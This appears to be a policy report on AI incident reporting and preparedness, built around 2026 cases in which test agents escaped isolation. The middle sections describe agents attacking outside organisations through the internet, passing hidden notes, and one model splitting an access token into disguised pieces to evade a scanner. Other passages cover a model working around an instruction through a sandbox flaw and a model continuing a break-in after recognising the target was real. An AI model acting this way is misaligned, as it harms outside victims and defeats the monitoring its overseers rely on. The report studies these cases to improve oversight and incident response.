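| 7. Verify containment before restarting | OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day |
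| 8. Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised | OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia |
| 9. Notify the government, and volunteer information about near misses | California's reporting law did not cover the July attack, according to state officials |
| 10. Share information publicly, preferably with an independent forensic audit | OpenAI set the terms of the outside inquiry |

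The close matches don't prove that the incidents produced the guidance. Security teams were limiting permissions, keeping logs and cancelling stolen passwords long before AI agents existed, and the practices draw on NIST's existing advice about cybersecurity incidents. The project also predates the attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the government to add AI to its existing incident-response practices. ExecutiveGov dates that plan to July 2025.

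The July attack more plausibly influenced the details. The advice to check an AI's findings with a different family of models is unusual, and it addresses a weakness in the July inquiry. The seventh practice includes replaying an incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it, as OpenAI did in August. It also includes a step that a general cybersecurity guide would have no reason to mention, "training-safe recovery", which means repairing a fault during training without rewarding the bad behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

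National Law Review's summary leaves out an important cause. Both July reports blamed tasks that agents could not solve as intended, but none of the ten practices tells developers to find and remove such tasks. A careful company might do so during the risk assessment that the guidance recommends before each test, but a company could also follow all ten practices and still give its agents a strong reason to look for a way out.

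Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the guidance, but National Law Review predicts that it will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, for example in a lawsuit. Federal guidance could also gain legal force through SB 53, which lets California designate a federal document as an alternative to its own reporting rules. A developer that chooses this alternative breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The October practices probably don't qualify in their present form, because the alternative must be at least roughly as strict as California's rules and they set no reporting requirements of their own.

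### NIST's plan for its main guide

NIST (2025) finalised the third revision of SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, in April 2025 and now plans to adapt it for AI. IR 8621, NIST's report on the May workshop, explains why. Participants warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A system can also cause harm through a wrong answer or an unsafe decision without being broken into, so a guide written mainly for intrusions may miss the problem.

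MeriTalk reports that NIST may also update its advice on keeping logs to cover the records that investigators need from AI systems, such as where data came from and how a model changed. Participants saw a conflict between keeping these records and protecting privacy, because the prompts and outputs that explain an incident may contain private information. They also wanted contracts to require suppliers to report incidents and keep evidence. This would help an organisation whose AI system runs on another company's model and a third company's servers, since each company may hold part of the record.

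NIST intends to look for further gaps by studying exercises and real incidents, which would let it update its guidance as new evidence appears. But the plan has no deadlines, so NIST can postpone the revision indefinitely. New York's office, by contrast, must report from January 2028.

### China's emergency-response system

China has added AI to its existing system for handling natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law has four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, limiting harm once one begins, and rebuilding afterwards. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention".

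TC260, a Chinese standards committee, applied the same four phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They advise companies to prepare before an emergency, monitor their systems continuously, act quickly and assess their response afterwards. Officials in the European exercises said they lacked agreed severity levels, but such levels speed up a response only if people know what they must do when an incident reaches each one.

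The guidelines aren't binding. China does have a legal reporting duty, but for a different purpose. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services have had to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly deal with content and security, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe are still underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to maintain safety frameworks like those of Western companies.

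Chinese regulators have also reacted quickly. In early 2026, many technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. An industry body then told organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and shut it down immediately. The regulators were responding to foreseeable failures in a widely used product, so they didn't have to wait for a disaster. However, restricting software in state bodies is much easier than controlling what a private laboratory does in its own tests.

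### Mandatory or voluntary reporting?

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They conclude that a reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them, but rarely does both well. An engineer who expects a fine will be reluctant to describe a mistake, but if nobody can be penalized, a company may prefer to keep its worst incidents secret.

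Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies took more care. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

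Voluntary systems are better suited to near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a law that covers only major harm would miss more than 99% of them. This suggests why California could wait years for its first report.

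The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US aviation regulator arranged for NASA to run it because NASA has no power to punish airlines or pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them as grounds for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the rail industry tried a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, so an independent host and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most railroads to join.

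AI may turn out more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. The October guidance calls for developers to share near misses with NIST, which, like NASA, doesn't regulate those who report to it. But National Law Review's summary mentions no legal protection for those who report, and advises companies to consider having lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports so that the companies can keep them out of court. The advice makes legal sense, but following it would make lessons harder to share. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in a lawsuit.

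Mandatory reporting rules also have weaknesses. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty for not doing so. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. A report could also reveal that the company broke its own safety framework, which is a separate violation with the same maximum penalty. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for later violations.

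Voluntary reporting can still add a lot. California learned the details of the July attack from OpenAI's disclosures and the outside investigators, not from its legal reporting system. But OpenAI disclosed the attack five days after the victim had made the breach public and called in the FBI. A company whose agents broke in unnoticed would have much less reason to come forward. It seems better to require companies to report serious events and to have a separate, confidential system for near misses. Wei and Heim's evidence supports this division, although they didn't compare its costs with those of other safety measures.

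### Acting after a single event

A dramatic incident can also lead to bad rules, because legislators may ban whatever happened to go wrong. A law against shared package stores would have removed the route OpenAI's agents used in July but would not have prevented the September escape, which used a different route. A ban on testing models with their safeguards switched off would be worse, since developers and governments need such tests to learn what a model can do.

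LawAI argues that incident reporting is particularly useful while experts still disagree about the technology, because observing real events can help settle those disagreements. Governments that wait to require reports go without this evidence. A reporting duty also commits a government to much less than a technical rule does. If the reporting threshold is too low, officials will read some unnecessary reports, whereas a mistaken ban could stop useful research for years.

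The reporting threshold could still be set too low. If California adopted the US agencies' definition of a control incident, it might receive reports of every significant action an agent took outside its task. Companies and researchers are already investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, and Wei and Heim warn that too many reports can overwhelm a reporting system. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. This would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach without requiring anyone to prove an injury.

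The number of reports would probably be manageable. By TechRadar's count, only about half of the 30 or so cases disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. Even if the true number were ten times higher, that would be about 150 reports in four months, which a small office could read. Legislators could make the rule expire after two years, so that they would have to review the reports before renewing it.

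## Why do lessons fail to carry over from one incident to the next?

A reporting law can get an account of an incident to an official, but the next incident may go the same way unless someone changes a procedure, a piece of software or a budget. Emergency services have struggled for decades to make such changes.

### Lessons written down and lessons put into practice

In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) compared official reports on large emergencies, mostly American, and questioned eleven senior US incident managers. The same subjects kept coming up: command, communications, planning, resources and dealing with the public. Reviewers of the response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 complained that no single person was in charge. Reports on the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina described similar confusion.

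The comparison was informal, and a subject as broad as "communications" will come up in almost any large emergency, including one that went well. The managers' explanations are more useful. Donahue and Tuohy describe learning as identifying a lesson, finding its cause, designing a new way of working, practising it and making it permanent. Organisations often stop before finishing these steps because writing the report makes people feel they have already learned. One responder admitted that his colleagues spent a lot of time on reports but never turned the lessons into training.

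Some reports were never likely to teach anyone much. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce "lessons learned" reports to prove that someone in authority has done something. In a later summary, Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, distinguishes five common outcomes of a disaster:

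- Politicians change policy without investigating, as with the USA Patriot Act after September 11.
- Officials publish a superficial report that states the obvious or protects them. He puts the White House's report on Katrina here.
- Investigators make recommendations, but the policy changes have little to do with them.
- Investigators do careful work, but nothing changes because of cost, delay or opposition.
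- Investigators do careful work and the organisation acts on it, as NASA did after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

The White House report on Katrina is also among the documents Donahue and Tuohy quote to show that command problems recur. If Birkland is right about the report, a finding may sometimes recur because it is safe to write.

Change can also be quick. Within 18 months of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, every police tactical team in the US had changed its active-shooter procedure, according to the incident managers. Parents everywhere were frightened, the local police admitted they had handled the shooting badly, and a police network sent the new procedure to every department. Fire services, by contrast, needed five years and many deaths to set up teams that rescue trapped firefighters, although many people in the field already knew the teams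 were necessary.

### What OpenAI knew before July 2026

A single company lost track of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and separates what its staff noticed at the time from what investigators reconstructed later.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the package store, and failed | Apparently nobody at the time |
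| 12–13 May | An agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and others began to find such notes | Apparently nobody at the time |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access; OpenAI doesn't say what the team did next |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network for ways in | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
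| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the store | Responders repaired the store, and cyber tests resumed two days later |

Two groups of staff had seen important parts of what the agents were doing, though nobody had the whole picture. The Indian Express was therefore only partly right that the agents hacked through systems for two months without anyone realising. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to move through the network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident in the same store did not grasp that this message board existed or why it mattered.

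They therefore treated the problem as a break-in and fixed the flaws that had allowed it. Rebuilding the store erased the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. The rebuild couldn't erase what the agents had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind the attack during the weeks when the board and the internet route were available. On 8 July, agents rebuilt the board by writing messages in folder names.

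Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because later tests would have used the same store. The decision to resume on 7 July was probably the better opportunity to prevent it. A manager who knew that agents had been cooperating and getting online since May would have had good reason to ask for a separate block on outgoing traffic before testing resumed.

OpenAI handled one software flaw much better. It informed JFrog, the company that makes the package store, on 6 July, a day after discovering the administrator-level break-in. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws to manufacturers, but OpenAI's staff had none for agents that passed notes to one another. After the attack, OpenAI promised severity levels and clearer responsibilities to fill that gap.

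### The earlier pause

OpenAI had also seen the underlying problem in another model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one kept trying. In one case, OpenAI's staff told it to post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolation and then posted them on GitHub.

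In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when it needed the token. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that judged one action at a time.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access.

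For one model, OpenAI found a cause, changed its practice and tested the change, which is what Donahue and Tuohy mean by learning. But it published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and wrote that access had resumed "several weeks ago". The new monitor was therefore probably in use before 11 July, when agents in a different part of the company broke into Hugging Face without comparable monitoring.

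OpenAI's reason for switching off its filters in the cyber test doesn't apply to a monitor that alerts staff without blocking the agent, because monitoring a model need not lower its score. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. OpenAI had useful protections in one setting but had not worked out which of them it could safely use in another.

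### One contractor and several developers

Irregular tests models' hacking ability for several leading developers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached the internet during its tests and broke into outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google also disclosed breaches by one of its models. The disclosures came out one developer at a time over about seven weeks, from late July to September.

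Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a break-in.

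In each test, Claude, Anthropic's model, had to find a piece of secret text by breaking into a fictional company. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did.

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, and continued.
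- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to go further. It had considered early on that the internet might be real, then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
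- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic found them quickly because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. In a later, wider search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. By then Anthropic counted four incidents, so the first review had either missed one or not covered it. All four happened in tests built by the same contractor.

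The companies broadly agree on the immediate cause. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test machines online, and admits that either company could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes OpenAI as citing a "testing environment misconfiguration". ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta gave a similar explanation for how its Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a weakness at a company Meta has not named. The Information first reported that the model also altered that company's internal systems, but Meta has not confirmed this.

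Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the company unintentionally made internet access available and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. Irregular told Semafor that no model had escaped from an isolated environment or done anything sophisticated, and that no issues remained open.

Google's case is less clear. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. ITPro found Google on Irregular's customer list, but that doesn't establish that the breaches happened in Irregular's tests.

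"Misconfiguration" is an accurate but incomplete explanation. A developer that looked no further would check its contractor's network settings and might never ask whether its own model stops when it reaches a real company. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developer wants). The four Opus 4.7 runs fit that description least well, because the model kept going after recognising the truth. Anthropic does plan more training on the behaviour that led Mythos 5 to publish its package.

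### What earlier sharing could have changed

No company could share what it had not noticed, and the delays differ mainly in how long that took.

| Case | Until the developer noticed | From noticing to warning the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breach, in April | Between 12 and 16 weeks | Three days, though one of its three victims was harder to reach |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Nine days after the first data theft | The same day |
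| OpenAI and Medicare | About 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Google's breaches in May | About four months until public confirmation, with no published breakdown | Unknown |

Anthropic was slow to notice what had happened, though it warned the victims quickly once it did. By the time it contacted them on 27 July, the April breach was 88 to 117 days old, so a company that kept its logs for 90 days might already have deleted the evidence. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything themselves.

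OpenAI's staff first saw forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the company's public disclosure. A short warning to other developers at that point could have prompted Anthropic to search its records then. The most useful warning would have been a general one to check whether isolated tests had ever reached the internet. Details of the software flaw that OpenAI's agents used to break out would not have helped, because Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open.

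An even shorter delay may have mattered in the UK. Anthropic discovered on Friday 24 July that Mythos 5 had published malicious code on the real internet. The next day, the model began trying to slip malicious code into a real open-source project during AISI's tests. Anthropic's account mentions warnings to Irregular and the three victims on Monday, but none to AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so AISI might not have cancelled the tests even if warned. But it could have watched them more closely over the weekend, and it didn't notice the problem until Tuesday. Developers could agree to warn everyone testing a model within 24 hours of discovering that it has attacked someone.

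Irregular was in the best position to connect the cases, because it worked for several developers that had little reason to confide in one another. Once Anthropic contacted it on 27 July, it could have checked every customer's tests for the same fault. It may have done so, but a confidentiality clause could make a contractor hesitate to warn its other customers. Developers can solve this by writing a duty to warn into their contracts.

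### What gets in the way

Liability is the obstacle companies have most reason to worry about. McGregor cites a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. He suggests that a company's lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements, so that engineers get the lesson without the company creating a document that helps a claimant. This could work within one company, but a requirement is easy to discard when engineers don't know the reason for it. An engineer who reads only "block outgoing traffic separately" may remove the block when it slows a test down.

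Blame has a similar effect inside public bodies. Managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said that agencies feared punishment for admitting mistakes and so removed the details that would have made a lesson usable. The agencies' reports also used different words for the same thing, and their accounts of one emergency could contradict each other. The AI field also uses terms inconsistently. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "failure", "hazard" and "safety incident" and prepare for federal reporting.

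The most likely explanation for what happened at OpenAI between 27 June and 7 July is that nobody was responsible for the whole problem. A security team would see a damaged server, while an alignment researcher might see agents learning to cooperate against instructions. Competition gives developers a reason to keep quiet about what their models can do, but neither competition nor liability explains this case, because both groups of staff worked for the same company.

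Staff turnover is a familiar cause in other fields. Donahue and Tuohy found that by the time a report on a disaster came out, the leaders who had wanted it had often left or turned to other things. The published accounts don't suggest that turnover caused either AI failure, since OpenAI lost its lesson in eight days. Turnover could still be a problem for promises that take a year to carry out.

### Remedies with a record

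Aviation has the longest record of confidential near-miss reporting, through the system NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots have a personal reason to use it, because the regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence if they break a rule by accident and report it within 10 days. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so a government can't offer them the same incentive. It could protect them from dismissal or lawsuits instead, but that would require new law.

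Removing names would also hide a reporter's identity less well than it does in aviation, because thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake but only a handful of companies could have run 1,200 agents in one test. Confidential reporting therefore seems more promising for small events that could have happened anywhere, such as an agent that tried to reach a forbidden address and failed.

Independent investigation boards can look into a failure without waiting for an invitation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for example, can demand documents and testimony. US law also bars claimants from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts. This protection addresses part of the fear McGregor describes. An AI board would need similar powers, staff who can read millions of words of agents' reasoning,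 and secure access to models that companies regard as their most valuable secrets.

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 with members from government and industry. It published reviews of the Log4j software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The board could not compel anyone to provide evidence. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members along with those of the department's other advisory committees, while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies.

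Congress created the NTSB by law and gave its members fixed terms, so a department can't shut it down by letter. An AI board set up by executive order would, like the cyber board, lack that protection, and would be most at risk when its findings embarrassed a powerful company or the government.

Public tracking of recommendations is the easiest remedy to copy. The US National Transportation Safety Board addresses each recommendation to a named body, publishes the reply and records whether the reply is acceptable. The US transport secretary must reply within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department. The board has long reported that recipients have accepted more than 80% of its recommendations, although it can't force anyone to comply.

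That figure needs care because the board decides for itself what counts as acceptable, and a minor change to a manual counts as much as a new safety system. Acceptance can also take decades. In 1970, the NTSB first called for automatic controls to stop trains from colliding. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them in 2020. But throughout that time, anyone could see that the recommendation was still open.

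This could start in AI without a new law. A nonprofit could list the promises developers have already made, with the date of each and the evidence that the company has kept it. One entry might read: "OpenAI, August 2026: a single compromised component will not be enough to reach the internet. Status: open, because a model in training got online through a configuration error on 20 September." Closing the entry would be harder, because someone would have to inspect OpenAI's systems. METR and the other assessors OpenAI signed up in November could do that if their agreements gave them access to the relevant controls.

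## Can past incidents prepare anyone for an incident without precedent?

A developer could keep every promise on such a list and still be unprepared for the next incident, because each promise responds to a failure that has already happened. The worst outcomes people fear from AI have never happened. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control at zero and notes that there is no established way to break such an event into steps and estimate the probability of each.

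A short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose companies have used capable agents widely for two years without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of 1.5 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, because e^(−1.5 × 2) is about 0.05. The two years are even weaker evidence about future risk if the rate is rising.

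Incidents without precedent may well be becoming more common, because AI systems keep changing. Sidhu and colleagues describe forecasting as a way to estimate the frequency of future incidents from patterns in past ones. That could work for deepfake fraud, where cases are much alike, but it works less well for new kinds of failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the incident record to an investment's past returns, which may not indicate future ones. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a model upgrade can also suddenly undo a developer's preparation, because staff have tuned the monitors to the old model's behaviour.

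A planner who works only from recent incidents will tend to prepare for similar ones. Governments have already had this problem when planning for other kinds of emergency.

### The wrong pandemic

*Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The national risk assessments contained only one pandemic-scale scenario, influenza, and officials assumed that it would represent all the others. They based their scenario for other new diseases on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. In 2019, the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths and the SARS-like one 200. No scenario covered a new virus that behaved like SARS but spread across the world.

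The gap mattered because the two scenarios led to different plans. Officials assumed that basic contact tracing would stop a SARS-like outbreak, and that many people would catch pandemic influenza whatever the government did. So nobody planned for contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic. Exercise Cygnus was unlikely to reveal this omission because it rehearsed an influenza pandemic. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that the plans failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus.

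Hallett rejects the claim that nobody could have foreseen COVID-19. SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Officials had records of relevant outbreaks but treated the size of one as the upper limit for future outbreaks. Someone planning for AI incidents would make the same mistake by assuming that the next escaped agents will stop on their own, as many did on 12 July.

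Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that her office lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. That constraint is real, but the inquiry still recommends replacing single worst-case scenarios with a wider range, according to its *About this module*.

### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 national planning scenarios, of which twelve were terrorist attacks and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the council left out floods and industrial accidents partly because it thought responders already knew how to handle them. Some state and local officials questioned the emphasis on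 terrorism. The Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* notes that the scenarios also became the basis for an exercise programme, so they influenced what responders practised as well as what they planned.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that this choice skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. GAO's analysis supports them only in part. Officials had used the scenarios to identify more than 1,600 tasks, then grouped the roughly 300 critical ones into 36 capabilities. Thirty of the 36, such as search and rescue, were useful in any kind of disaster. The capabilities needed for terrorism and for other disasters differed mostly in prevention, because intelligence work can stop a bombing but not a hurricane.

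Spending was more lopsided. The Department of Homeland Security gave state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism, and local responders looked for equipment they could also use in ordinary emergencies. Planning from a narrow set of scenarios can therefore produce a fairly general list of what responders need, while most of the money still goes to one kind of threat.

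### What new incidents have in common with old ones

The next serious incident may have a new cause, but people will still have to notice it, decide who is in charge, warn those affected and stop the system responsible. In 2026, these tasks went wrong in cases with different causes. For example, the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began in different ways, but neither company noticed until its models had broken into other organisations.

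Older disasters show a similar pattern. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) find common organisational causes behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that a company can complete all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists organisational errors that recur across past disasters, which it calls "unlearned lessons".

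Researchers chose these cases because they ended badly, so the comparison is weak evidence for predicting which AI company will fail. It is more useful for deciding what to practise, because whatever the cause of an incident, a company needs a working alarm and a person with authority to act.

Near misses can also show the early steps of a larger accident. One of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get online through the package store two months before others used the store to attack Hugging Face. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Such a model would probably have to leave its test environment, obtain credentials and go unnoticed, and AI agents did all three in 2026. An exercise designer could take those steps from real logs and invent only the copying and what came after it.

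Some failures may produce no near misses. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards could weaken through ordinary work. Staff grant exceptions to access rules and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while reviewers check more AI-written code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety. An incident database, which already over-represents newsworthy failures, would contain nothing about this until a failure occurred.

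### Planning from capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments ask what capabilities they would need in many different AI crises, instead of trying to rank those crises by likelihood. The UK's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Under the proposal, planners would write a varied set of scenarios, rate each government capability against each scenario, and use an explicit rule to set priorities.

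The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, the planners set three "axes" in advance, each a question with two possible answers. This gives eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one. In the cyber class, the axes are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI system acts alone or a person approves its actions.

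This procedure makes planners consider combinations they might otherwise overlook. One of the eight cyber combinations is an unintended attack by systems acting alone, using a capability that few people have. This describes the Hugging Face attack well. The researchers worked on the paper between June and August 2026, so the match doesn't count as a prediction, but a government that had filled in the same grid a year earlier would have had to describe a similar attack.

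When several scenarios fit one combination, the planners choose the most severe one, which tilts the collection towards extreme events. Four complete classes would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the collection's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

A capability is an action combined with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters judge each capability in each scenario on five points:

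- *A* (applicable): does the scenario create a need for it?
- *D* (deployable): could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- *N* (necessary): would the response fail without it?
- *E* (effectiveness): how much would it help, from 1 (negligible) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
- *X* (externalities): what would using it cost, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe or lasting harm to people)?

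The first three are yes-or-no questions, scored 1 or 0. Each scenario also has a severity, *S*, of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence.

The "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many possible futures without doing severe damage. For a capability *c*, it counts the scenarios *s* in which the capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful:

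NR(*c*) = |{*s* : *A* = 1 and *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of scenarios in this set". Other rules use the same ratings with different conditions:

| What the government wants | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No regret | *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 |
| Only measures that change the outcome | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 |
| No harm to third parties | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 |
| No gap that would ruin the response | *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 |
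| Insurance against the worst case | *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 (a footnote gives *S* ≥ 2) |

The name "no-regret" is too strong. The rule accepts capabilities with significant side effects and ignores what they cost to build and maintain, so a government could easily regret an expensive capability that scored well.

### A small example

The ratings in this table are invented. "N" marks a capability that is necessary in that scenario.

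| Capability | Agents attack hospitals (*S* = 1) | Criminals use a stolen model to cut power in several countries (*S* = 2) | A model copies itself to rented computers (*S* = 3) | Terrorists release an engineered virus (*S* = 2) | No-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach developers and foreign governments at any hour | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | *E* 2, *X* 1 | 4 of 4 |
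| Order data centres to stop a model | *E* 3, *X* 2 | *E* 1, *X* 2 | *E* 3, *X* 2, N | Not applicable | 2 of 4 |
| Disconnect part of the national internet | *E* 2, *X* 3 | *E* 2, *X* 3 | *E* 3, *X* 3, N | Not applicable | 0 of 4 |

The data-centre order counts in the hospital and self-copying scenarios. It does not count in the criminal scenario, because the criminals could run their stolen copy elsewhere, or in the virus scenario, because the virus is already spreading. Disconnecting the internet never counts because its side effects are always severe.

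The insurance rule (with *S* = 3) instead selects the data-centre order and the internet shutdown, because it covers only the self-copying scenario and excludes side effects. It leaves out the round-the-clock contacts, which would help in that scenario but aren't rated as necessary. A government that followed the no-regret rule would fund the contacts first and might never prepare to disconnect the internet.

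The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of rule. If the planners added four variations on the hospital attack with the same ratings, the score for the data-centre order would rise from 2 of 4 to 6 of 8, even though nothing in the world had changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the collection acts as a hidden set of weights. Declaring the axes in advance makes that bias easier to see but doesn't remove it.

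### What the pilot found

The team has tried the method only on a small scale. The researchers, rather than a panel of experts, rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full grid of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells. Each cell may need five judgements, so a single rater might have to make about 9,000.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The researchers suggest that, if this holds in a full study, a government could start work before deciding how much risk it will accept. But four of the five rules require *E* ≥ 2, so their similar rankings are unsurprising. Under the rule that requires *E* = 3, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment led with 32%.

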